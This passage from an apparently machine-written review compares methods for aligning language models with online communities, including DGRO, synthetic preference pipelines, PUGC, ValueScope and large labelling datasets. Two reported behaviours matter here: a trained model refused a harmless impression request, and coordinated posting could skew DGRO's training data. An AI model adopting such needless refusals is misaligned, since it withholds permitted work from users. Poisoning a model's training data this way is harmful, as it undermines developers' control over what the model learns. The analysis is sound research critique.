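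Gerard and Volkova compared DGRO with an off-the-shelf model, the same model prompted with examples of community replies, and supervised fine-tuning on the community's text. The table shows how often the judges preferred DGRO's answer.

| Community | Posts | DGRO over off-the-shelf model | DGRO over examples in the prompt | DGRO over supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 9.2 million | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
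| Eating disorders, forums | 1.6 million | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 43,000 | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| Conflict documentation, VKontakte | 8.3 million | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is the most informative, because both models learned from the same text and only DGRO added preference pairs. DGRO won by a small margin in all four communities. Its win rate on Reddit is 53.8% in the paper's table. The 95% confidence interval runs from 50.7% to 56.9%, so that result is barely distinguishable from a tie. The paper's text instead gives 58.8%, with a p-value below 0.001. That p-value fits 58.8% but not 53.8%, so the table may be wrong.

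Three language models (GPT-5-nano, Claude-4.5-Haiku and Gemini-2.5-Flash) judged which answer was more relevant and which sounded more authentic, meaning closer to the community's usual tone and framing. Each model judged every comparison three times, with the answers in random order.

The paper states in its abstract that human annotators and domain experts also preferred DGRO, but the only win rates it reports come from the model judges. Three experts for each community looked at 50 examples and compared a model's answer with a real member's reply, rather than comparing two models' answers. They agreed with each other moderately (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the model judges matched the majority of experts in 78% of cases. This is reasonable evidence that the judges can compare a model's answer with a member's. Choosing between two models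 trained on the same posts is probably harder, and the experts did not check how well the judges do it.

Small biases in the judges could account for margins of 4 to 8 points. DGRO trains a model towards typical replies, so its wins would mean little if the judges preferred predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for such a preference in two families of models with 7 billion parameters, which judged pairs of short stories at successive stages of training. When the models were asked which story was better, training hardly shifted their choices towards the more predictable one. A shift of up to 2.7 points on an average pair is still consistent with the data, which is not negligible next to a lead of 3.8 points. Training did make the judges more sensitive to length and to the order of the stories, and randomising the order corrects only for the order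 bias.

Relevance and authenticity are also different from safety, which matters a great deal in an eating-disorder forum. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers to clinical questions tended to be longer and to score worse on safety-critical criteria. In one of Gerard and Volkova's examples, a person writes that they are about to binge. The fine-tuned model mostly repeats that it is sorry, while the DGRO model acknowledges the difficulty and suggests pausing to breathe. The second answer reads better, but a clinician would have to judge whether it is good advice.

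### Typical replies and preferred replies

Density measures how typical a reply is, so DGRO works only to the extent that communities prefer typical replies. *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception* (Tran and Ostendorf, 2016) provides separate evidence that communities sometimes do. It measured how closely discussion threads matched the style of their subreddit, based mainly on common words and parts of speech. In all eight subreddits, threads with a closer match had higher scores, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.53. Threads that were closer in topic did not score higher, and in four subreddits they scored significantly lower. This may be a problem for DGRO, because its encoder learned to match texts by meaning. But DGRO compares answers to the same question, which removes much of the difference in topic.

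A preference for typical text may also have little to do with any particular community. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which annotators favoured answers to which language models assign higher probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct. Some qualities that win votes are also popular across communities. Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *The Language of Approval*, studied 11 million posts from 100 subreddits and estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in readability raises the odds of a high score by about 40%. Toxic language and hedging lowered the odds.

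If clear, polite replies are common on r/AskHistorians, density could predict votes there without capturing the subreddit's norms on sources. To check, one could score pairs of r/AskHistorians replies using the density of replies from r/AskSocialScience. If accuracy hardly fell, the method would be measuring general qualities of a good reply.

The reference pool in the SHP test makes the distinction between typical and preferred sharper, because it contained the losing comments as well as the winning ones. If a share $\pi$ of the pool consists of preferred replies with density $p_+$, and the rest have density $p_-$, then

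$$p_{\text{pool}}(x) = \pi\, p_+(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_-(x)$$

A candidate can score highly by resembling many replies, whether or not members liked them. On the gardening forum, members might be tired of the three replies about watering and have voted heavily for the one about blight, but the scores in the example would still be 0.67 and 0.17.

*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) avoids this problem by estimating the ratio of $p_+$ to $p_-$, which is high only where preferred answers are relatively more common. The method requires labels showing which group each answer belongs to. A forum with votes or records of removed posts could supply them, but an archive containing only the posts could not. DGRO might be more accurate with a pool limited to well-received replies, since the mixed pool probably made the SHP test harder.

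### Distant candidates and repeated posts

DGRO ranks candidate replies even when all of them are poor. Gerard and Volkova give an example from an eating-disorder community discussing whether pharmacies' own preparations of the weight-loss drug semaglutide are safe. A real member replied that nobody could guarantee their safety. The two candidates generated during training were a confused question from a supposed pharmacist and a one-sentence definition of the keto diet. DGRO ranked the definition higher, so it became the preferred answer in a training pair.

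In the one-dimensional example, candidates at 2.0 and 2.2 are both far from every accepted reply, and both have densities below one in a million. But the first density is about 400 times the second, so the ranking looks decisive. DPO receives only the order of the two candidates, so it treats this pair the same as a meaningful one. A developer could reduce the problem by discarding pairs in which both densities are very low.

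Repeated posts can also distort the ranking. Gerard and Volkova warn that coordinated users could use votes and engagement to influence what DGRO learns. If the pool is not filtered by votes, posting alone would be enough. On the gardening forum, adding three identical replies at 0.7 to the existing four raises the density at 0.7 from 0.17 to 0.52 and lowers it at 0.15 from 0.67 to 0.39. One member could therefore reverse the ranking without any upvotes, so a developer should at least remove duplicates and limit how many replies each member contributes.

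Gerard and Volkova consider DGRO best suited to large, stable communities with established norms and values that fit the model's purpose. They think people still need to supply the labels for communities that are small, polarised or changing quickly, or that have harmful norms. They advise against applying DGRO across a whole platform, because the replies it learns from reflect who takes part and who has power. They also want the people affected to be consulted before anyone uses it for a mental health forum. Without governance, community consent and a way to seek redress, they would use DGRO only to study communities and would not deploy models trained with it.

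## Using a language model to turn a community's writing into training data

DGRO uses a community's text only to rank answers that already exist. A language model (the converting model) can instead read the text and write training data from it, including the questions. This works on writing that has no votes or replies, such as a rulebook, and it costs very little. But the data then reflect how the converting model interprets the community, as well as what the community wrote.

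Suppose an experienced member of the gardening forum posted this advice: "Yellow lower leaves usually mean a watering problem. Push a finger into the soil and look at the roots. Don't buy feed until you've done both." Different pipelines would turn this post into quite different training data.

### Writing preference pairs from a document

Padhi and colleagues, at IBM, worked with official documents instead of posts. They split IBM's 46-page business conduct guidelines into 78 passages and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 38. Their converting model was Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral. Mixtral wrote questions about each passage and answered them from the passage alone, which gave examples for supervised fine-tuning. The preference pairs took three steps:

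1. Mixtral judged whether a passage contained anything about values, and the pipeline dropped passages that did not.
2. Mixtral wrote a question about a realistic situation, an answer faithful to the passage and an answer that contradicted it.
3. The pipeline marked the faithful answer as preferred.

Mixtral might use the gardening post to write the question "My tomato's lower leaves are yellow and the garden centre has plant food on offer. Should I buy some?" The faithful answer would be to check the soil and roots first, and the unfaithful one might be to buy the plant food and use a double dose. The method does not use votes or replies, so it would produce pairs from a post that every other member disagreed with, just as it would from any other post.

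The rejected answer is also easy to improve on, because the prompt tells Mixtral to make it incorrect as well as unfaithful. A model could therefore learn to avoid bad advice without learning anything particular to the forum. It would learn more about the forum if the rejected answer gave competent advice that another forum might well prefer, such as recommending a fertiliser.

The IBM guidelines produced about 164,000 pairs, or more than 2,000 per passage. A passage of roughly half a page doesn't contain 2,000 separate points, so most of the variety must have come from Mixtral.

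Padhi and colleagues trained a smaller model, Mistral-7B, with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. For comparison, they trained Mistral-7B to predict the raw text of each document. Some versions used retrieval, which adds the most relevant passage to the prompt. Another language model, Prometheus-2, judged which of two answers was more faithful and relevant. The table gives each version's average win rate against the other four.

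| Version of Mistral-7B | IBM guidelines | Declaration of Human Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text, with retrieval | 52.4% | 49.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, with retrieval | 38.9% | 49.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with retrieval | 39.0% | 47.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.3% | 64.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 61.5% | 64.0% |

Training on the preference pairs with DPO made almost no difference. Without retrieval, it raised the win rate by about one point on the guidelines and lowered it by about one point on the Declaration, although the paper describes the DPO model as best on every measure in both cases. The researchers set the learning rate for DPO a hundred times lower than for supervised fine-tuning, so DPO may hardly have changed the model.

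The advantage over training on raw text is also less clear than it looks, because the raw-text version always used retrieval, which lowered the other versions' scores. When both versions used retrieval, the raw-text version won about 60% of comparisons on the guidelines and a little under half on the Declaration. A fair comparison would need a raw-text version without retrieval, which the paper doesn't include.

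*PLURAL* (2026) uses a similar prompt but starts from people's answers to a survey about values. A language model turns each participant's answers into questions someone might ask an AI, each with a preferred and a dispreferred answer. This improves on inferring views from a document because the participants stated their own views, but the model still has to guess which chatbot answers they would prefer.

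### Giving each community its own answer

He, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Community-Cross-Instruct*, wanted models that could answer surveys on behalf of online communities. They collected posts and comments from five political subreddits and three about diet, dating from 2019 to 2022. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A clustering program sorts the comments by topic.
2. For each topic, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, receives 50 comments from each subreddit.
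3. GPT-4o writes three open questions with a short answer for each subreddit, and two multiple-choice questions with each subreddit's choice.
4. Supervised fine-tuning on a subreddit's open answers produces a model for that subreddit, and the multiple-choice questions test it.

The prompt told GPT-4o to rely only on the comments, not on what it already knew about the subreddits. In one example about taxing legal marijuana, the text it generated for r/Liberal favored spending the revenue on public services, and the text for r/Anarcho_Capitalism favored little or no tax. Generating all the data cost about $7.

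The gardening forum would need a second community for comparison, such as a forum for commercial growers. The post about yellow leaves would be one of 50 comments from the gardeners. GPT-4o might generate a question about what to do first when a tomato's lower leaves turn yellow, with the answer "Check the watering and roots before buying anything" for the gardeners and "Test a leaf and adjust the feed" for the growers. If a few of the other commenters blamed blight, the gardeners' single answer would probably not reflect their view.

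He and colleagues did not form preference pairs. A developer could form them by marking the growers' answer as rejected when training the gardeners' model. The growers' answer would be more useful for this than a deliberately wrong one, because both groups' answers are reasonable but only the gardeners' answer suits their forum.

The table shows how often each model chose the same option as GPT-4o. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%.

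| Test questions | Model | 300 comments in the prompt | Fine-tuned | Subreddit named in the prompt | Fine-tuned and named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, topics may overlap with training | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7% | 60.2% | 61.6% | 63.0% |
| Politics, topics may overlap with training | GPT-3.5 | 45.3% | 58.8% | 51.2% | 60.5% |
| Diet, topics may overlap with training | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6% | 69.2% | 65.8% | 67.8% |
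| Diet, topics may overlap with training | GPT-3.5 | 59.1% | 66.2% | 64.9% | 65.7% |
| Politics, new topics | Llama-3.1-8B | 20.2% | 55.5% | 54.9% | 60.9% |
| Politics, new topics | GPT-3.5 | 50.1% | 62.6% | 64.2% | 66.5% |
| Diet, new topics | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3% | 61.3% | 58.9% | 60.3% |
| Diet, new topics | GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 63.7% | 61.1% | 62.6% |

Naming the subreddit in the prompt, without any training, did nearly as well as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning scored higher in six of the eight rows, but by more than 4 points in only one. There were about 140 political questions with overlapping topics, so sampling error alone could move the averages for those questions by about 8 points either way.

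Fine-tuning clearly beat putting 300 comments in the prompt. Llama did worse with the prompt partly because it often wrote text unrelated to the question instead of choosing an option, and on politics it scored below chance.

Naming a community in a prompt works when the model was trained on a lot of text about it. *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports similar success with a prompt telling a model to answer as a Russian military blogger. After the researchers tried several wordings, the model's framing of events in Bucha and Mariupol came close to the framing that human annotators had recorded. But a model's training data may include nothing about a gardening forum with 1,000 members, so the forum's name would help little and its text would help much more. He and colleagues make the same argument for communities that have no name, such as clusters of users who repost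 each other.

### Using members' own words as the answers

A developer can train a model on a community's writing without rewriting it. Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, used tweets word for word as the training answers. They collected 2.6 million tweets about eating disorders, dieting and body image, and defined communities as clusters of users who retweeted each other. They took up to 10,000 tweets from each of six communities and paired each tweet with one of 20 general instructions, such as "What would you tweet?" They added 52,000 ordinary instructions and answers so that the model could still do other tasks.

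The researchers compared the fine-tuned Llama-3 models with one that had not been fine-tuned but had 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt. A classifier that identified the community behind 74% of real tweets scored 0.53 (F1, where 1 is perfect) on tweets from the fine-tuned models and 0.40 on tweets from the prompted model. The fine-tuned models' tweets also had embeddings closer to those of real tweets in five of the six communities. An annotator who knew these communities picked the fine-tuned model's tweet as the better match in 248 of 300 comparisons.

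With this method, the gardening post would become the answer to "What would you post?" This would keep the member's blunt "Don't buy feed", which another model might change if it rewrote the post. But the trained model would learn to write posts rather than answer a newcomer's question. It would also learn whatever else members write, and Chu and colleagues found that their models reproduced the communities' harmful content about eating disorders.

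Chu and colleagues used a language model for Twitter to select the most predictable tweets, so members who wrote in unusual ways had less influence on the data.

In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) kept the members' words but made the task closer to answering. Their model sees a post and the comments leading up to a reply, and learns to write the member's actual reply. They collected 16 million comments from 112 subreddits related to city life and trained on the ten largest communities. A classifier used to identify which of the ten communities a generated reply belonged to scored only 0.262, where chance is about 0.1.

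They also tried grouping users by what they wrote about instead of by subreddit. This made the replies more like real text overall but harder to tell apart, with a score of 0.132. A developer may therefore have to choose between a model that sounds distinctively like one community and one that sounds natural.

### Scoring answers against a post

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, used posts to judge a model's answers. They call the method PUGC. Its steps are:

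1. A language model reads a post and writes a question that a reader might have.
2. The same model checks whether the post contains enough information to answer the question, and the pipeline drops the question if not.
3. The model being trained writes several answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ to the question $x$.
4. Prometheus, a model trained to grade answers against a reference text, gives each answer a score $r(a_j \mid x, d)$, where $d$ is the post.
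5. The answer with the highest score becomes the preferred one and the answer with the lowest score the rejected one, and DPO trains the model on the pair.

The model might turn the gardening post into the question "Why are the lower leaves of my tomato plant yellow, and what should I do?" One of its answers might start with watering and roots, and another with a lack of nitrogen and a suitable feed. Prometheus would probably score the first higher because it agrees with the post. The model writes both answers in its own words, so the member's post affects what the assistant recommends but hardly affects its writing style.

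Tan and colleagues tested PUGC on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general questions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with its own, and a correction reduces its bias towards long answers. After PUGC and DPO, Mistral-7B had a length-controlled win rate of 35.93%. It reached 26.56% with the same method and grader but prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset.

| Source of questions | Reference for grading | Grader | Length-controlled win rate |
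|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 17.11% |
| UltraFeedback | None | Prometheus | 26.56% |
| Posts | None | Prometheus | 31.12% |
| Posts | The matching post | Prometheus | 35.93% |
| Posts | A random post | Prometheus | 16.74% |
| UltraFeedback | None | Skywork | 30.85% |
| Posts | The matching post | Skywork | 16.12% |

About half of the 9.37-point gain came from using questions written from posts, before any post served as a reference. Tan and colleagues note that these questions resembled AlpacaEval's more than UltraFeedback's did, which may be why they helped.

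The choice of grader also matters a lot. Using the reward model Skywork as the grader raised the UltraFeedback baseline's win rate to 30.85%, which would nearly halve PUGC's lead. But that figure needs checking, because the paper reports identical win rates and answer length for a different experiment.

The other half of the gain depends on the posts, and using a random post removed the whole benefit of training. A matching post may help by revealing what its writer prefers, or simply by containing a good answer that Prometheus can use to check a response's facts and coverage. The AlpacaEval result doesn't distinguish between these two effects, but three features of the study suggest that PUGC mostly improved general answer quality.

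Most of the 60,000 texts came from a large collection of training data that includes web pages, encyclopedia material, mathematics and computer code, not from any one community. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, chose the better answer to a general question without reference to any community's preferences. The grading instructions give the lowest score to answers that "resemble a forum post rather than a direct answer", and at most a middling score to answers that appear to come from someone other than an AI assistant. An answer in the gardening forum's style would therefore lose marks for it.

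A test on book reviews from Goodreads came closer to measuring a community's preferences. A model trained on the reviews had a win rate 7 points higher than one trained on the general texts. But the test questions were about books, and GPT-4 Turbo again judged the overall quality of the answers, so the model may have learned how to discuss novels without learning what Goodreads members like. To check, the researchers could have graded the same answers against reviews from two communities with different tastes and seen whether the rankings changed.

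Training with PUGC also reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA from 52.3% to 42.8%. Scott and Roberts saw a drop on the same test after training with Reddit scores as the reward. Tan and colleagues did not report a TruthfulQA score for the model trained on UltraFeedback, so preference training in general may be the cause.

### Estimating how a community reacts to tone

Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ValueScope*, used language models to measure a community's norms instead of writing answers for it. They adapted a 1966 theory from social science, the return potential model, which describes a norm as a curve showing how much a group approves of each level of a behaviour. They drew these curves for 13 subreddits on gender, politics, science and finance, and for six qualities of a comment: politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and length. For all of these except length, which they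 measured by counting characters, the method works as follows:

1. GPT-4 compares pairs of comments and picks, for example, the more formal one. A small classifier learns from these choices and gives every comment a formality score.
2. Llama-3 rewrites real comments in five versions, from very casual to very formal, while keeping the content the same.
3. A model trained on the subreddit's votes predicts the score of the original comment and of each rewrite.
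4. The change in predicted votes, set against the change in formality, gives a point on the curve.

In the paper's example, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises formality by 0.2 and the predicted vote score from 2 to 5, so the method attributes the 3 extra points to formality. The models that predict votes use the comment, the title of the post and the time of posting. On pairs of real comments, they picked the higher-scoring one 73.9% of the time.

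Many of the curves match how the subreddits describe themselves. The political subreddits liked neutral and formal comments about equally, but their preference fell steeply as comments became more casual. r/askscience preferred serious comments, in line with its rule against jokes. It also preferred supportive comments, more strongly than its parody, r/shittyaskscience, did. All 13 subreddits preferred supportive comments to toxic ones.

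A developer could turn these curves into training data by building preference pairs, each with two versions of a comment, and marking the version nearer the top of the curve as preferred. On the gardening forum, a pair might be a blunt and a friendly version of the same advice about watering. Votes on real comments rarely isolate the effect of tone like this, because two members hardly ever give identical advice in different tones.

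No member voted on the rewrites, so the curves depend on how well a model trained on real comments can judge machine-written ones. Annotators who knew the subreddits thought 71% of the rewrites were suitable to post, compared with 91% of the originals. They took half of the rewrites for human writing, compared with 81% of the originals. In interviews afterwards, they said that being "politically correct" was a strong sign of machine writing. A friendlier rewrite may therefore differ from the original in other ways too. Comparing two rewrites of the same comment, instead of a rewrite and the original, would remove much of this problem.

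### What the converting model adds

The problem the annotators had noticed is a general one. A language model that restates what people wrote tends to change its meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave models human essays along with expert feedback and asked them to correct only the grammar, but the models still changed the meaning significantly. In a separate study of people writing with language models, heavy use led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question.

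A converting model has far more freedom to reword a post than a model correcting grammar. It might turn the gardener's "Don't buy feed until you've done both" into "Consider checking the soil and roots before purchasing fertiliser", which keeps the advice but makes a firm rule into a suggestion. If this happened across thousands of posts, the assistant would sound milder than the forum, and its developer might conclude that the members have no strong views about fertiliser.

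One of Padhi and colleagues' examples may show the same effect. The original Mistral-7B agreed to do an impression of Donald Trump, but after training on data from the Declaration of Human Rights, it replied that it was an assistant and couldn't do impressions. Nothing in the Declaration forbids impressions, so the refusal may well have come from Mixtral's own tendencies, carried over through the training answers it wrote.

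The converting model may also misread what a community likes. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise the comments that 15 subreddits valued. Models given only a prompt missed more than 80% of them, and adding the surrounding conversation helped only partly.

*Handle with CARE* (2026) reports a related weakness in models that simulate how subreddits react. Giving a model information about a community made its simulation much closer to the community's general attitudes and tone, but most of the improvement disappeared at the level of single posts. This is a serious problem for pipelines that write training data, because each training example answers a specific question. A converting model could reproduce gardeners' general attitudes and tone but still be wrong about what they would say to someone with yellow tomato leaves.

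A developer can easily check how much the community's posts contribute by having the converting model answer the same questions without seeing the posts. If most of the answers are the same, the pipeline is mainly copying the converting model's views into the new model.

### When the same model writes the test

Errors of this kind are hard to detect if the model that converts the writing also supplies the answers counted as correct in the test. In Community-Cross-Instruct, GPT-4o wrote both the training answers and the test, often from comments on the same topics. If GPT-4o misunderstood a subreddit, a model that learned the misunderstanding would score higher than one that understood the subreddit. He and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their accuracy figures, and say they could not find another model that wrote data of the same quality.

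People who knew the topics answered 20 of the political questions and 10 of the diet questions after searching the subreddits for members' views. These annotators chose the same option as GPT-4o 55–75% of the time for the political subreddits they covered and 50–70% of the time for the diet subreddits. The paper calls this strong agreement, but it leaves GPT-4o's answers doubtful for a quarter to a half of the questions. For r/EDAnonymous, an eating-disorder forum, the annotators matched GPT-4o on 5 of 10 questions, while the fine-tuned Llama matched it on 72% of the test. The gap is consistent with Llama having learned GPT-4o's reading of the forum, though ten questions are too few to be sure.

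The way GPT-4o wrote the questions also affects how the communities appear in the data. The answers for r/Liberal and r/Conservative agreed barely more often than they would by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.01), which He and colleagues took as a sign of deep polarisation. But their prompt told GPT-4o to write questions that would separate the subreddits, so questions on which liberals and conservatives agree had little chance of appearing. A model trained on this data may therefore exaggerate how far apart the groups are.

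A follow-up, *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025), covered 30 pairs of contrasting subreddits, such as r/Parenting and r/Childfree, and hid their names from GPT-4o by calling them "r/A" and "r/B". Hiding the names makes it harder for GPT-4o to rely on stereotypes, although 50 comments about not wanting children would still reveal which one is r/Childfree.

GPT-4o's answers agreed with human annotators more closely than in the earlier study, with a kappa of 0.815. The annotators' task was also easier, because they chose between two options instead of four and the researchers left out unfamiliar subreddits. GPT-4o still wrote both the examples and the test, and the best of 13 language models matched its answers about 65% of the time, compared with the 81% the paper gives for human experts.

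A similar problem arises when the judge is related to the converting model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that language model judges favoured models trained on data the judges had written, in most of the combinations it tested. This bias may have affected Padhi and colleagues' results, because Mixtral wrote their training data and the reference answers for their test, and the version of Prometheus-2 they used as a judge was built from Mixtral. They considered a human study infeasible. Tan and colleagues avoided the problem in their main result, because GPT-4 Turbo judged a model that had learned from another company's models.

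A developer could use one model to write the training data and an unrelated one to write the test, but the two might share misconceptions about a community. Asking the members is more direct. He et al. tried posting their survey questions in the subreddits, but moderators immediately removed the posts, and some subreddits banned the researchers' accounts.

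## Asking members to label answers directly

Direct labelling needs a community's cooperation, which He and colleagues lacked when moderators removed their survey. If members cooperate, they state their preferences themselves, so a developer no longer has to guess them from posts or votes. But the developer still decides whom to ask, which questions and answers to show them, and how to combine their choices, and each decision can change the result.

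The largest open multilingual dataset of this kind is Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected, mostly at the technology company Meta, and describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For each comparison, a person chose the best of four answers written by Meta's Llama model. Each choice gives three preference pairs, so the dataset can supply about 700,000 pairs.

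The "communities" in this dataset are national samples. The labellers in Italy, for example, don't share a forum, a profession or a set of rules. The dataset is a good guide to running a large labelling project, but researchers can't use it to learn what any self-organised group prefers.

### Recruiting people and choosing questions

Meta hired the labellers through a data-labelling platform, which paid them $28–90 an hour depending on their country and education. The researchers wanted each national group to resemble that country's generative AI users. They fell short, partly because people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call, and partly because everyone had to know some English. A gardening forum could more simply invite its own members, although those who reply may differ from those who don't.

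Labellers can write their own questions or answer questions the developer has prepared. An earlier dataset, PRISM, relied on people's own questions. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific in late 2023. Participants talked to models from a pool of 21 about anything they liked, about their values or about something controversial, and rated the answers. This gave a good picture of what people wanted to discuss, but only one person labelled each question, so the data can't show how two people would judge the same answers.

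In Community Alignment, labellers began with prepared questions and then wrote their own. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts. Llama wrote the prepared questions, with instructions to avoid politics, health and several other sensitive subjects, so labellers' opinions on those subjects come mainly from the questions they wrote themselves. The gardening forum could take its questions from newcomers' posts and include subjects that divide members, such as weedkiller.

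### Generating the candidate answers

Labellers can choose only from the answers they are shown. Developers usually produce these by running a model several times on the same question, with some randomness in its word choice, so the answers may differ in wording but recommend much the same thing.

Zhang and colleagues compared people's choices with the answers of 21 language models. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast, and chose among four short answers. One was Llama's default answer, and the researchers had selected the other three to express different values.

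Most of the requests concerned one of two dimensions that the social scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel identified in worldwide surveys. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and tolerance. GPT-4o placed the models' own answers on the same dimensions, and was correct on about 80–91% of the answers that the researchers had labelled.

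In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of participants scored at or above the models' lowest scores on both dimensions, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that model answers match 41% of human preferences.

The 41% figure leaves out every case in which a participant chose Llama's default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with 25% for random picking, so the default was often what people wanted. Leaving out those choices also leaves very few for placing each person on the two dimensions. About 14 of a participant's 20 requests concerned those dimensions, so a typical American has only five or six choices that count. Even if people had picked at random among the other three answers, about 40% would count as matching the models, assuming three choices on each dimension and that the models' lowest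 scores were at the midpoint. The figure is therefore weak evidence that people's values differ from the models'.

The answer sets are better evidence that labellers lacked options. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival-oriented one, so a labeller who wanted a traditional answer usually could not choose one.

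A simple calculation shows why generating a few more answers would not help much. If each answer has probability $p$ of being traditional, the chance of at least one in a set of $n$ is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.04$ and $n = 4$, this gives 15%. Reaching 60% would take 23 answers, far more than a labeller can comfortably compare.

Zhang and colleagues instead used negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely in the same set. They prompted a single model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%, although they named neither in the prompt.

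They then tested whether models could learn more from these sets. They generated answers to PRISM's questions in three ways, and GPT-4o chose the answer in each set that best expressed a given value. The table shows how often GPT-4o rated an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as expressing that value more strongly after supervised fine-tuning and DPO than before; 50% means no change.

| Value | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, negatively correlated answers |
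|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Using 21 models helped much less than asking one model for variety. The researchers also tried three other ways of steering models, and a larger Llama model. Negatively correlated answers did better than independent answers in 31 of 32 comparisons. But GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the trained models, so the test shows only that a model can learn a value when the answers express it, not that the trained models suit people better.

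Answers that differ in values may also not differ in the ways that matter to a particular community. For the tomato question, a model might write one answer for organic gardeners and another for enthusiasts of new technology, without asking about watering in either. The gardening forum would probably learn more by specifying the differences it cares about, or by including a real member's reply among the four answers.

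### Own opinion or a rubric

Community Alignment told people to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company or anyone else might value. PRISM also did not define a good answer. OpenAI's contractors instead followed a rubric, a written standard for what to reward.

A rubric makes careless work easier to spot, because a label can break the rules. When people give their own opinions, an unusual choice may be sincere. Zhang and colleagues therefore used attention tests in which only one answer was relevant to the question. In one test, the answers to a request for a school science essay were an essay, a cruise booking, a recipe and a joke. The researchers also asked for written reasons and checked a sample. They removed more than 350 people for repeated failures.

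Labellers gave written reasons for 44% of the comparisons. One labeller preferred an answer about children because its advice was measured and allowed for each child developing at their own pace. The choice alone would not have shown this. Developers can also use such reasons in training.

### What happens to disagreement

Having several people label the same question shows how far they disagree, but a developer who trains one model still has to combine their choices. The usual way is to pool all the pairs and run DPO. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, explain what this does when labellers fall into groups with different tastes. With enough data, DPO ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory:

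$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

This is the probability that a randomly chosen labeller prefers answer $y$ to another answer $y'$ drawn from the dataset's mix of candidates $D$.

In one of their examples, three groups of equal size judge a long, a medium and a short summary. The first three rows below give each group's score for each summary. The last row gives each summary's average chance of winning against the other two, calculated from the scores with the Bradley–Terry formula.

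| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Chance of winning | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average score but wins most often, because a comparison records only which answer won, so a strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one. Group 1 prefers the long summary to the medium one by 3 points, which gives the long summary a 95% chance of winning, compared with 50% if the group liked both equally. Group 3 prefers the medium one by only 1 point, which gives it a 73% chance. The margin in this example is tiny, and a model trained on such data would treat the three summaries almost alike. That would still be a poor result for Groups 1 and 2, who care a great deal about length.

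The ranking also depends on which answers the developer generated. In another example, raising one answer's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two comes first. Even an unlimited number of labels would not fix this. A developer who uses negatively correlated sampling to add unusual answers may therefore also change the ranking of the ordinary ones.

Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous labels can't reveal the average score across groups. Knowing which labels came from the same person makes a partial correction possible, so a forum should record a pseudonym with every label. PRISM and Community Alignment both record which person gave each label.

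In practice, pooling may do less harm than the theory suggests. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants after two years to compare four models without knowing which was which. One model had been trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and another had also learned a separate adjustment for each person. Participants picked the personalised model's first answer in 31.8% of trials, the pooled model's in 28.5% and the original model's in 22.0%. They picked the fourth model, which received a description of the person in its prompt, in 17.7%. After longer conversations, people rated the personalised model only 1.5 points out of 100 above the pooled one.

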